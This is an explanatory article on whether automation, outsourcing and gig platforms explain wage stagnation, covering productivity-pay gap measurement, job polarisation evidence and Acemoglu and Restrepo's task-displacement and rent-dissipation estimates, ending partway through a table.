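# Automation, gig platforms and wage stagnation: what the labour evidence shows

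## Have wages stagnated, and what would count as a cause?

Wage stagnation is a long period in which ordinary workers' pay, adjusted for inflation, grows slowly or not at all. Economists argue most about the United States, where output per hour of work has roughly doubled since 1973 while the hourly pay of rank-and-file workers has risen by less than a third. Britain, Italy and Japan have also had long periods of flat pay. Popular accounts usually blame technology, saying either that machines and software took the stable middle-income jobs or that phone apps replaced those jobs with insecure piecework. Economists have proposed several rival explanations, including import competition, weaker unions, lower minimum wages and the power of employers over workers who have few alternatives. What these explanations need to account for depends a good deal on how one measures pay.

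### The terms

A *real wage* is hourly pay adjusted for inflation. A worker whose wage rises from $20 to $21 while prices rise by 5 per cent has had no real raise. The *median wage* is the wage that half of workers earn less than and half earn more than, while the *mean* is total pay divided by the number of workers. If five people earn $12, $15, $20, $30 and $100 an hour, their median wage is $20 and their mean is about $35. If the top earner's pay doubles, the mean rises to about $55 but the median stays at $20.

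*Productivity* is output per hour worked. The *labour share* is the part of production income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as buildings, machines and patents. *Automation* is the use of machines or software for tasks that people used to do, such as welding car doors or running a payroll. A *gig platform* is an app or website that matches workers, most of them legally self-employed, to single paid jobs such as rides, deliveries or freelance projects.

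Official US statistics measure gig work poorly. The main figures on median pay, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), exclude everyone who is self-employed. The labour share includes the self-employed, but the agency assumes that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector, according to the technical notes to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If self-employed drivers earn less than that, the measured labour share is too high. So if gig work has made pay worse, these series would tend to understate the effect.

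### The American record since 1973

The most convenient long series comes from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning Washington think tank with union ties. *The widening productivity-pay gap* gives two quarterly indexes from 1948 to the third quarter of 2026. One tracks net productivity, which is output per hour minus wear and tear on buildings and equipment. The other tracks the real hourly pay and benefits of private-sector production and nonsupervisory workers, roughly the 80 per cent who are not managers. The pay index is a mean, not a median, but leaving out executives keeps it fairly close to ordinary pay.

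From early 1948 to early 1973 productivity rose by 115 per cent and pay by 94 per cent. The changes since then, worked out from the same indexes, look like this:

| Period | Productivity | Real hourly pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 1973 to Q4 1996 | +20.5% | −3.0% |
| Q4 1996 to Q4 2002 | +12.9% | +11.3% |
| Q4 2002 to Q3 2008 | +8.4% | +0.9% |
| Q3 2008 to Q1 2009 | +3.3% | +5.4% |
| Q1 2009 to Q1 2014 | +5.1% | +0.6% |
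| Q1 2014 to Q4 2019 | +8.7% | +7.3% |
| Q4 2019 to Q3 2026 | +13.6% | +5.8% |
| Whole period | +97.8% | +31.0% |

Real wages fell for almost a quarter of a century, grew nearly as fast as productivity around the turn of the millennium, stopped growing, and then grew at a decent rate again after 2014. They jumped in the winter of 2008–09 because consumer prices fell sharply when the oil price collapsed, while nominal hourly wages did not fall.

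The pandemic at first made wage growth look stronger than it was. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the real median weekly earnings of full-time employees rose by 7 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the number of full-time employees fell by 12.6 million. The layoffs fell mostly on low-paid people, and their absence from the sample raised the median. The median then fell back as they returned to work and inflation rose sharply. By the third quarter of 2026 it was only about 2 per cent above its level at the end of 2019, even though pay at the bottom had grown unusually fast for several of those years.

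Gig platforms may have hurt particular workers, but they cannot have started the stagnation. Uber carried its first paying passengers in 2010, after the long decline of 1973–96 and the flat years of the mid-2000s. The apps spread fastest from 2014 to 2019, which were among the better years for pay.

### Twenty-four dollars or thirty-three

In *The Wage Standard*, Arindrajit Dube, a labour economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimates how much workers lost as wages fell behind productivity. According to a review of the book in The American Prospect, nonmanagerial wages grew by around half a per cent a year between 1980 and 2019, while productivity grew roughly three times as fast. The median hourly wage in 2019 was about $24 after adjusting for inflation, but it would have been close to $33 if the postwar link with productivity had held.

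The difference comes from compounding. One percentage point a year is hard to notice in a pay packet, but over 39 years it adds up to nearly 50 per cent.

The $33 figure is a benchmark, not a forecast. It assumes that productivity would have grown just as fast if ordinary pay had kept up with it. EPI suspects it would have grown faster, since the years of unequal growth were also years of slow growth. Someone who thinks large rewards at the top spur investment would expect slower growth. The $9 shortfall is also not evidence for any particular cause. Dube puts more weight on unions, minimum wages and employers' power than on technology, but that conclusion needs evidence beyond the shortfall itself.

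### The parts of the gap

A little arithmetic shows why researchers using the same government data can disagree about the size of the productivity-pay gap. For any year:

productivity ÷ real median wage = (1 ÷ labour share) × (consumer prices ÷ output prices) × (mean compensation ÷ median compensation) × (median compensation ÷ median wage)

This is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels except the two quantities on the left. Compensation here means wages plus benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions. The gap widens when any of the four factors grows, and each factor corresponds to a choice a researcher can make.

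Productivity figures normally adjust for changes in the prices of everything firms produce, including machinery and software, while real wages adjust for changes in the prices of what households buy, including rent and medical care. Household prices rose faster over most of this period, so a worker's pay could keep up with the value of output while its purchasing power grew more slowly than productivity. The choice of consumer index also affects measured pay, because the Consumer Price Index has tended to rise a few tenths of a point faster each year than the Federal Reserve's preferred index of personal consumption prices. A difference of 0.3 points a year from 1973 to 2019 lowers measured real pay in 2019 by about 13 per cent.

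Employers have paid a growing share of compensation as benefits, so a chart that counts only wages overstates the gap between pay and productivity. EPI's chart includes benefits, so this criticism does not apply to it.

The choice between mean and median pay makes the biggest difference. In a 2015 paper for EPI, Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel found that net productivity grew by 72 per cent from 1973 to 2014, mean hourly compensation by about 42 per cent and median hourly compensation by about 9 per cent. They attributed nearly three-fifths of the gap between productivity and median compensation to rising pay inequality among workers, most of the rest to the divergence between consumer and output prices, and only about a tenth of the total gap to the falling labour share.

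### Is the stagnation overstated?

Martin Feldstein, the Harvard economist who had chaired Ronald Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, thought that the familiar chart compared the wrong things. In *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008), he used mean total compensation and adjusted it with the same price index as output. On that basis, pay and productivity grew at about the same rate between 1970 and 2006. These choices remove three of the four factors in the formula above and leave only the labour share, which had not changed much by then. The comparison is a good test of whether employers as a group were paying workers as a group in line with what they produced, but a poor test of how the median worker fared, because the mean includes chief executives' bonuses.

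In *The American Dream Is Not Dead* (2020), Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, disputes the claim that pay has been frozen for decades. Strain measures from around 1990 and prefers the consumption price index. The starting date matters a lot, because even on EPI's own indexes, nonsupervisory pay rose by 28 per cent from early 1990 to the end of 2019. Pay has therefore not been frozen, but productivity rose by 55 per cent over the same years, so a large gap between the two remains.

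American Experiment, a conservative think tank in Minnesota, goes further. In *Productivity and pay are linked*, it claims that the lag largely disappears under proper analysis, citing *Productivity and Pay*, a 2017 paper by Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers. But Stansbury and Summers accepted that typical pay had fallen behind, and tested whether faster productivity growth still brought faster pay growth. Using data from 1973 to 2016, and allowing for unemployment, they found that an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with an extra 0.7 to 1 point of growth in median and mean compensation, and an extra 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and nonsupervisory workers.

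The two findings are compatible. In a summary for VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, Stansbury and Summers explain that other forces can make pay and productivity drift apart without breaking the causal link between them. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021) later separated the two ideas in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada*. "Divergence" is how far productivity has outgrown pay, and "delinkage" is how far extra productivity growth fails to bring extra pay growth. They found divergence in both countries.

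In *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*, published the day the original paper came out, the Economic Policy Institute objected that minor changes to the way the model handles unemployment substantially weaken some of the results. This objection is serious because productivity growth has had only a few big swings since 1973, and the most useful one, in the late 1990s, coincided with very low unemployment. How much credit productivity growth and low unemployment each deserve for that period's raises depends on the details of the statistical model.

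The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) has the stronger case on whether the gap exists. *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) aims to compare the typical worker's pay with the rise in living standards that productivity made possible, and for that purpose it is right to leave out managers, count benefits and subtract depreciation. EPI's case about causes is weaker. It argues in *The widening productivity-pay gap* that "intentional policy decisions" drove the divergence almost entirely. Its chart shows that pay and productivity diverged when policy changed, but computers were also spreading through offices and factories as they diverged, and the chart cannot separate the effects of the two.

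### When productivity itself is slow

Pay can also stagnate because there is little new output to share. Britain after 2008 is the standard case, and its main problem was that productivity almost stopped growing. Output per hour had grown by about 2 per cent a year in the decades before the financial crisis, but grew by roughly half a per cent a year in the decade after it. Average real pay did not get securely past its 2008 level until the 2020s. *Have Productivity and Pay Decoupled in the UK?* (2021), by Andreas Teichgraeber and John Van Reenen, found that mean compensation had stayed close to productivity since 1981. The median had lagged somewhat, mainly because of wage inequality and the growing cost of benefits such as pensions.

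Replacing workers with machines on a large scale should raise output per hour, since fewer people produce the same goods. A country where both pay and output per hour are flat does not appear to have automated on that scale, unless the machines were barely more productive than the workers they replaced.

Productivity growth has slowed in America too. Output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 0.8 per cent a year from then until 1996. Had the postwar pace lasted until 2026, output per hour would be about five times its 1973 level instead of twice. Few economists think that pace could have lasted, but measured against postwar expectations, the slowdown has cost American workers more than the gap between productivity and pay has.

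### Where things stood in late 2026

In 2026 pay again fell behind prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put median full-time earnings at $1,232 a week in the third quarter, up 1.5 per cent on the year, while consumer prices rose 3.5 per cent. Real mean hourly earnings had risen 1.1 per cent during 2025 (BLS, *Real average hourly earnings for all employees increased 1.1 percent over the year*, 2026), but EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* (Gould and Fast, 2026) found a 0.3 per cent fall for low-wage workers. The October 2026 edition of the BLS's *Real Earnings* gave a first estimate that real mean hourly earnings fell 0.7 per cent over the year to September. The November edition revised the fall to 0.5 per cent and reported no change from September to October. The BLS could not give an annual figure for October because the government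 shutdown had stopped it collecting prices in October 2025.

In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a labour share of 52.9 per cent for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The December edition of its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a new low of 52.7 per cent for the third quarter. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose by 2.4 per cent and real hourly compensation by 0.7 per cent. The compensation figure is positive while both earnings figures are negative, largely because it covers everyone from cleaners to chief executives and includes benefits.

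The record-low labour share in the second quarter may not mean that machines are replacing people. The labour share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than labour costs. In the year to the second quarter, labour cost per unit in the business sector rose by 1.4 per cent, while output prices rose by 4.7 per cent. The part of the price that does not go to labour, which covers profits, interest, depreciation and some taxes, rose by 8.6 per cent per unit. Automation could produce that pattern, but so could a burst of inflation in which firms raised prices faster than wages.

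### Two towns

Most of the better studies of automation, trade and platforms avoid this kind of guesswork by comparing places or groups of workers. These comparisons are often convincing, but their results are easy to misread.

Suppose two towns of equal size, Ashby and Milton, both pay $20 an hour. Ashby's factories install robots, while Milton has no factories. Ten years later the wage is still $20 in Ashby but has risen to $22 in Milton. Economists would use a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the unaffected town ($2) from the change in the affected one ($0). By this method, robots lowered Ashby's wage by $2 an hour relative to Milton's.

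Now ask what robots did to the average wage across both towns. That depends on what wages would have been without any robots, which nobody observed:

| Wage in both towns without robots | Effect on Ashby | Effect on Milton | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23 | −$3 | −$1 | −$2 |
| $22 | −$2 | none | −$1 |
| $21 | −$1 | +$1 | none |
| $20 | none | +$2 | +$1 |

Every row fits the data exactly. Milton's wages might fall because people who lost their jobs in Ashby move there and compete for work. They might rise because robots make Ashby's goods cheaper, leaving households everywhere with more to spend on Milton's restaurants and builders. The comparison gives only the $2 difference between the towns, because subtraction cancels whatever affected both equally. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. To turn this relative effect into an effect on the general level of wages,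 a researcher has to add a model of how the towns trade and how workers move, or find evidence at the national level.

Comparisons between occupations, or between workers with and without degrees, also measure only relative pay. Typists' pay could fall behind nurses' pay even if automation made the average worker richer. Such relative losses may still explain much of the stagnation in median pay. If the people who lost ground were concentrated in the middle of the pay scale, their losses would hold the median down while the mean kept rising, and that difference is the largest part of the American gap between productivity and median pay.

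## Have stable middle-income jobs disappeared?

Mid-paid factory and office jobs have made up a shrinking share of employment in the United States for more than forty years, and in Western Europe since at least the early 1990s. Economists call this *job polarisation* when employment also grows at both ends of the pay scale, in professional work at the top and in services such as cleaning and catering at the bottom. Polarisation could help explain why median pay in the United States fell so far behind mean pay, but only if people who would once have held those mid-paid jobs ended up earning less.

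### Routine work

The standard explanation comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers replace people in *routine tasks*, those that follow rules explicit enough to program. Adding up a ledger and fitting the same part to every car are routine, unlike persuading a client or cleaning a hotel room, which takes eyesight and dexterity that nobody could write down rules for. They combined a government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation with American employment data for 1960 to 1998, and found that industries that computerised faster also moved away from routine work faster.

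Bookkeepers and machine operators mostly earned mid-range wages, so replacing them would reduce the number of mid-wage jobs. Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market*, explained why low-wage work grew as well. People without degrees who could no longer find routine work went into food service, cleaning and care. Among American workers without a college education, service occupations rose from about 13 per cent of working hours in 1980 to about 20 per cent in 2005. In places that started with more routine work, employers adopted computers faster and more of the less-educated workers moved into services. This comparison between places has the same limits as the one between Ashby and Milton.

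Europe showed a similar pattern. In *Explaining Job Polarization* (2011), Goos, Manning and Salomons sorted occupations in 16 countries into low-paid, middling and high-paid groups and tracked hours worked from 1993 to 2006. Low-paid work grew relative to middling work in every country, and high-paid work did so in every country except Portugal. Routine tasks explained more of the shift than offshoring (moving work abroad), and changes in wage-setting institutions explained little. The published version, *Explaining job polarization* (2014), extended the data to 2010.

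Goos and colleagues' model also allows for jobs that automation creates indirectly. In an example they take from Paul Krugman, a hamburger needs one bun and one patty. If a new technique halves the labour needed to make patties, hamburgers get cheaper, people buy more of them, and bun-makers hire more workers. Goos and colleagues found that these shifts in demand offset part of the polarisation.

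Sweden and Norway were among the 16 countries, and real wages grew strongly in both over the period, so a country can evidently lose a good part of its middle-income jobs without ordinary workers' pay stagnating.

### The latest shares

The most useful recent count for the United States is by Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, who put together census and survey data going back to 1880. Some of their figures for shares of all jobs:

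| Occupations | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar work | 40% or more (1960) | about 20% (2024) |
| Sales | 10.8% (2012) | 9.1% (2022) |
| of which retail sales | 7.5% (2013) | 5.7% (2023) |
| Business occupations | 4.4% (2012) | 5.8% (2022) |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 6.5% (2010) | nearly 10% (2024) |

Secretarial and administrative jobs, together with back-office work such as billing, have lost more than half their share of employment since 1990. Professional occupations, a broad group that includes teachers, managers, doctors and lawyers, now account for about 45 per cent of jobs.

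Job polarisation in the strict sense seems to have ended about a decade ago. It was strong from 2000 to 2010 and weaker from 2010 to 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, according to Deming and colleagues, the employment shares of low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share of high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than 4. Low-paid service work had stopped growing in the early 2010s, probably because hiring for it had become more expensive.

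Middle-income work has continued to shrink since. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, calculates that the number of American customer service representatives grew by 3.2 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019 and fell by 4.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. There are about 2.9 million of them. The number of receptionists followed a similar pattern.

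### Did the bottom really grow?

In *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn found that low-wage occupations gained employment share only from 2002 to 2012, and that their apparent earlier growth came from changes in the official occupation codes. They argue that automation therefore cannot explain both polarisation and the rise in wage inequality, which was already steep in the 1980s. The figures from Deming and colleagues cannot settle when low-wage work began to grow, because for the years before 2000 they rely on Autor and Dorn's method of matching old codes to new ones.

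An earlier draft, *Why Are Fewer Workers Earning Middle Wages* (Hunt and Nunn, 2017), grouped employees by their own hourly pay rather than by occupation. Hunt and Nunn split the 1979 workforce into four equal groups, kept the dividing lines fixed in real terms, and counted the people in each group up to 2016. In 2014 dollars, the bottom group earned $11.69 or less and the top group more than $25.18. The two middle groups shrank steadily, but the top and bottom groups generally moved in opposite directions, whereas under polarisation both would have grown at once.

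Grouping workers by pay comes closer to what most people mean by middle-income jobs disappearing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of computers, since a cashier who gets a large enough raise moves up a group without any change in the work. It does show that a smaller middle can be good or bad news, depending on whether people moved up or down.

### Where the middle went

After adjusting for booms and recessions, Hunt and Nunn found that women have moved up since 1982, with far fewer in the bottom wage group and far more in the top one. Men moved down sharply in the 1980s and have moved up slightly since 1992. The decline of manufacturing, and especially of unions, accounts for some of the men's losses in the 1980s.

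Studies that follow the same people over time give a less favourable picture of routine jobs. *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2012) uses a survey that tracked American families from 1976 to 2007. The more able routine workers tended to move up into professional and managerial work, and the less able moved down into manual services. Those who moved down had slower wage growth than those who stayed for up to two years, but faster growth over longer periods. Cortes's later review, *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (2019), reports that men who stayed in routine jobs had significantly slower wage growth than men who left, even those who left for lower-skilled manual work.

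Among men who went on working, the routine workers who did worst were often the ones who kept their jobs. Many others stopped working. The review attributes most of the fall in routine employment to men with little education and women with a mid-level education, who used to work mainly in routine jobs and have become increasingly likely to have no job. Wage comparisons leave out people without jobs.

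Relatively little of the decline in routine jobs came from changes in the make-up of the workforce. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) studied how often people entered and left these jobs, and found that changes in the behaviour of the young mattered most. Some middle-aged workers, such as machinists, were laid off, but a good deal of the decline happened among people at the start of their careers.

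Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) found in *Robotization and occupational mobility* that the chance of moving to a better-paid occupation has also fallen sharply since 2000, partly because of industrial robots.

### Are jobs less stable?

Stability in a labour market can mean that the mix of occupations changes slowly or that people keep their jobs for a long time.

For the first measure, Deming and colleagues added up the changes in every occupation group's share of employment, decade by decade. The calmest period was 1990 to 2017. The most turbulent was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, the railways shed workers and office work boomed. Ordinary Americans' pay grew fastest in those turbulent decades, so large changes in the mix of jobs do not hold pay down on their own. It probably helped that many people leaving farms could move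 into better-paid factory and office jobs.

Evidence on how long people keep their jobs is mixed. Federal Reserve economists Raven Molloy, Christopher Smith and Abigail Wozniak found in *Changing Stability in U.S. Employment Relationships* (2020) that the share of workers with less than a year at their employer had been falling since at least the mid-1990s, across most industries and types of worker. Fewer people were moving from one brief job to another. But the share of men with 20 years or more at one employer had also fallen. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employees' median time with their current employer rose from 3.5 years in 1983 to 3.9 years in 2024. The workforce aged over that period, and older people have usually been in their jobs longer, so one would expect a small rise even if people of any given age were staying no longer than before.

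Jobs that men might hold until retirement have therefore become rarer, but the labour market as a whole has not become one of constant hiring and firing. These surveys cover employees, so they miss people whose main income comes from self-employed platform work. Lower turnover can also hold back pay, because people who change jobs less often get fewer of the raises that come with moving. Topel and Ward (1992), in *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, found that moves between employers accounted for at least a third of young American men's early wage growth.

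### The same job at a different firm

Jobs can also get worse without disappearing. Many large firms that used to employ their own cleaners, guards and warehouse staff now buy the same work from contractors.

*Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?* (Dube and Kaplan, 2010) compared American janitors and security guards employed by contractors with those employed directly, using data from 1983 to 2000. Contracting out lowered janitors' pay by 4 to 7 per cent and guards' pay by 8 to 24 per cent, and it reduced health benefits for both groups. Differences in skill or working hours did not explain these losses. The paper concluded that the workers had lost *rents*, meaning the amount by which a job pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Industries that had historically paid above the going rate were the most likely to contract the work out.

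The German evidence is stronger because it follows the same jobs as they move from a firm to a contractor. In *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure*, Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2017) searched social security records for groups of workers who left a firm together and reappeared at a contractor in catering, cleaning, security or logistics. These workers' wages fell by about 10 to 15 per cent relative to wages in similar jobs that stayed in-house. Goldschmidt and Schmieder attribute about 9 per cent of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s to contracting out in cleaning, security and logistics.

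Contracting out probably has a modest direct effect on average pay. If firms had contracted out a tenth of all jobs and pay in those jobs had fallen by 12.5 per cent, average pay would be about 1.25 per cent lower. The indirect effect could be larger, because a cleaner whose employer could call in a contractor is in a weaker position to ask for a raise, but neither study measured that.

This outsourcing did not require gig apps or automation. Dube and Kaplan's data end in 2000, long before the apps, and the contractor's cleaners did the same work with the same tools. Technology may still have made outsourcing easier. Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank that focuses on inequality, reports in *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* that digital tools help companies monitor workers under such arrangements, and that many employers have reorganised and deskilled work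 so that they can outsource it more easily.

### Two kinds of clerk

Counting jobs is a poor way to find out what happened to pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, begin with two occupations that both did a lot of routine work in 1980 and both went through computerisation:

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62m | 1.11m | $13.07 | $18.17 |
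| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54m | 1.48m | $14.30 | $12.43 |

*Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), a later essay by the same two authors, reports that the number of accounting clerks fell 32 per cent while their pay rose 39 per cent. The number of inventory clerks rose 175 per cent while their pay fell 13 per cent. Computers therefore appear to have hurt accounting clerks if one looks only at jobs, but inventory clerks if one looks only at wages.

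Autor and Thompson argue that pay and employment depended on which tasks computers took over. For accounting clerks, software took over basic bookkeeping and left the problem-solving, which needs training. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so pay rose and the number of clerks fell. For inventory clerks, software took over the harder tasks, such as checking stock records and computing prices, and left counting and shelving. Almost anyone could do that work, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

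Researchers compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 American occupations to see which tasks each had lost or gained. They rated a task as more expert if the words describing it were more specialised and rarer in ordinary English. In occupations that lost their more expert tasks, pay fell relative to other occupations and employment rose. In those that lost their simpler tasks, relative pay rose and employment fell. Losing tasks was not in itself associated with lower pay, though occupations that lost tasks did shrink.

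The theory does not rule out other causes for any single occupation. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen simply because each clerk could do more and businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. Online shopping has increased demand for inventory clerks by creating a lot of work for stockers and order fillers, and weaker unions or contracting out in logistics may have contributed to the clerks' falling pay.

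The pay figures also track occupations rather than individual workers. Many of the accounting clerks included in the 2018 average of $18.17 were not accounting clerks in 1980, and that average excludes a bookkeeper who lost her job in 1995 and went to work in a shop.

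## How does automation lower wages, and how much does it explain?

Researchers who follow occupations lose track of a bookkeeper who takes a job in a shop, but those who follow demographic groups still count her, because her sex, schooling and age group do not depend on her job. Acemoglu and Restrepo followed groups in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021; published in *Econometrica* in 2022), and produced the best-known estimate of automation's effect on American pay. The estimate depends on a model of how firms divide work between people and machines, and much of the argument about it concerns that model.

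### How the model works

In the model, production takes many tasks, and firms give each one to the group of workers or the machine that can do it most cheaply. Suppose a painter in a car factory earns $24 an hour and paints 12 doors an hour, which is $2 a door. If a new robot can paint a door for $1.50, the firm buys the robot. It would have kept the painter if the wage had been below $18 an hour.

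Automation here means that machines become able to do a task that only people could do before. Improving a machine that already does a task has a different effect. When a faster car-painting robot replaces an older one, no painter loses work, cars get cheaper and wages tend to rise.

When robots take over painting cars, the people who used to paint them have fewer tasks to compete for, and their wage falls until firms find it worth hiring all of them for other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *displacement effect*. The *productivity effect* works in the opposite direction. Cheaper painting makes cars cheaper, which leaves buyers with more money to spend, so firms need more of the tasks that people still do. This raises everyone's wage, including the painters'.

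Automation also has *ripple effects*. Former painters apply for warehouse and delivery jobs, which holds down pay there. Warehouse workers lose out even though their own work was not automated, and the painters lose less than they would if they had nowhere else to go.

Leaving ripple effects aside, the model gives a simple rule:

change in a group's wage = (1 ÷ λ) × (growth in total output − share of the group's tasks lost to machines)

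Lambda (λ) measures how readily firms do more of one task and less of another when their relative costs change. Acemoglu and Restrepo take a value of 0.5 from earlier research, so 1 ÷ λ is 2. If automation raises output by 14 per cent, wages rise by about 18 per cent for a group that lost 5 per cent of its tasks and fall by about 12 per cent for a group that lost 20 per cent. A group's wages rise only if the percentage growth in output is larger than the percentage of tasks the group lost.

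### Measuring lost tasks

No survey recorded which tasks each group lost after 1980. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"*, infer the loss from where people worked and what happened to the labour share in those industries. They calculate a group's *task displacement* by working out the following product for every industry and adding up the results:

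(share of the group's wages earned in the industry) × (the group's relative specialisation in routine jobs there) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share caused by automation)

Take an invented group that earns 60 per cent of its wages in car manufacturing and 40 per cent in retail. In car manufacturing, routine jobs supply 45 per cent of the group's wages but only 30 per cent of the wages of all the industry's workers, so the group's relative specialisation is 45 ÷ 30, or 1.5. In retail it is 0.8. Automation has cut the labour share by 20 per cent in car manufacturing (from 60 to 48 per cent of the industry's income, say) and by 5 per cent in retail. The sum is

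0.6 × 1.5 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.016 ≈ 0.20

so the group has lost about a fifth of its tasks.

The formula relies on the assumption that machines take over only routine work. Routine jobs made up 30 per cent of wages in car manufacturing, so a 20 per cent fall in the labour share means machines took two-thirds of the routine work. The group's routine work was 45 per cent of its work in that industry, and two-thirds of that is 30 per cent, which matches 1.5 × 0.20.

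The fall in the labour share needs two corrections before it can measure lost tasks. Machines do the work for less money than people did, so firms spend less on those tasks, and the labour share falls by less than the share of tasks that moved to machines. Allowing for this raises measured displacement by about a tenth in a typical industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, also allow for the possibility that the automated jobs were unusually well paid. Losing such jobs cuts the wage bill by more than it cuts the amount of work, so they then divide the estimate by 1.35. With both corrections, the invented group has lost about 16 per cent of its tasks.

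### Five hundred groups

Acemoglu and Restrepo sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the country. They compared each group's real hourly wage in 1980 and 2016. By the 2025 measure, groups with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks, while those in the middle and lower middle of the 1980 wage scale lost 15 to 20 per cent of theirs.

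The 2022 study attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure (how the wages of different groups compare) to the relative wage losses of groups that specialised in routine work in fast-automating industries. Acemoglu stressed in comments published by Robohub that a single variable explained this entire share.

In the 2025 version, a group with 10 percentage points more task displacement had relative wage growth about 24 per cent lower, and displacement explained 66 per cent of the differences between groups. Some of that could reflect other changes that favoured graduates or women, or the decline of manufacturing. When Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for education, sex and how well each group's industries did, the reduction in wage growth fell to about 20 per cent and the share explained fell to 53 per cent.

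These results concern relative wages only, as Acemoglu and Restrepo point out. Their regressions compare groups, as the earlier example compared Ashby with Milton, so the productivity effect cancels out because it raises every group's wage alike.

In their 2022 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo used their full model, which includes productivity and ripple effects, to estimate how automation changed the general level of wages. They estimated that between 1980 and 2016 it cut the real wages of men without a high-school degree by 8.8 per cent, while raising total factor productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) by only 3.4 per cent.

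In this version of the model, the average wage must rise by the productivity gain divided by the labour share, so a 3.4 per cent gain implies that automation raised average pay by a little over 5 per cent. On this account, automation moved pay away from less-educated workers while adding a small amount to total pay, so it did not cause the average wage to stagnate.

### Jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere

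In the 2022 model, people in the same group earn the same wherever they work. In practice, a worker in a car plant may earn far more than an equally able worker in a shop, because a union negotiated a better wage or the employer pays extra to make people work hard and stay. This extra pay is a rent, like the one janitors and guards lost when firms contracted out their jobs. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added rents to the model in their 2025 paper, the small gain in average pay almost disappeared.

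Firms decide whether to automate by comparing the cost of the machine with the wage they have to pay, so they have most to gain from automating jobs with rents, which pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a factory job pays $30 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do an hour's work for $27. The firm installs the machine and saves $3 an hour. The worker moves to the $20 job and loses $10 an hour. The economy is $7 an hour worse off, because it spends $27 on a machine to replace labour worth $20 elsewhere. If the job had paid $20, the firm would not have automated it.

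Getting rid of overpaid jobs makes an economy less efficient because firms hire for those jobs only as long as an extra worker's output covers the high wage. An extra worker therefore produces about $30 of output an hour in the $30 job and about $20 in the $20 job, so moving people from the first to the second lowers output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss *rent dissipation*.

If firms automate a group's well-paid jobs first, wages should fall most in the upper part of that group's pay scale, which is roughly what happened. For each 10 percentage points of task displacement, wages fell by about 16 per cent in the lower 40 per cent of a group and by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile the fall was about as small as at the bottom, possibly because machines could not do some of the very best-paid jobs. The pattern remained after controlling for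 minimum wages.

It also fits the fact that wage inequality among workers without a college degree levelled off in the 1990s and then declined, while inequality among graduates kept rising. This was hard to explain with older theories of computers and skill.

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the fall in wages at the 30th percentile as the loss to workers who earned no rents, and any larger fall at higher percentiles as lost rents. By this measure, lost rents account for a fifth of exposed groups' relative wage losses, and automated jobs paid about 37 per cent more than the group's workers could earn elsewhere. Some of that premium might have been compensation for unpleasant or dangerous work rather than a rent. Adjusting for job quality, using a 1977 survey of working conditions, lowered the estimated premium to 28 per cent.

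They then estimated the same quantity in a different way. They measured how much each kind of job overpaid, and checked whether exposed groups had moved out of the jobs that overpaid most:

| Evidence that a job overpaid | Estimated extra pay in automated jobs |
|---|---|
| Paid more than other industries and occupations in 1980 | 39% |
| People who lost such jobs took large pay cuts in their next one | 20% |
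| People rarely left for another employer | 28% |
| People rarely quit into unemployment | 45% |

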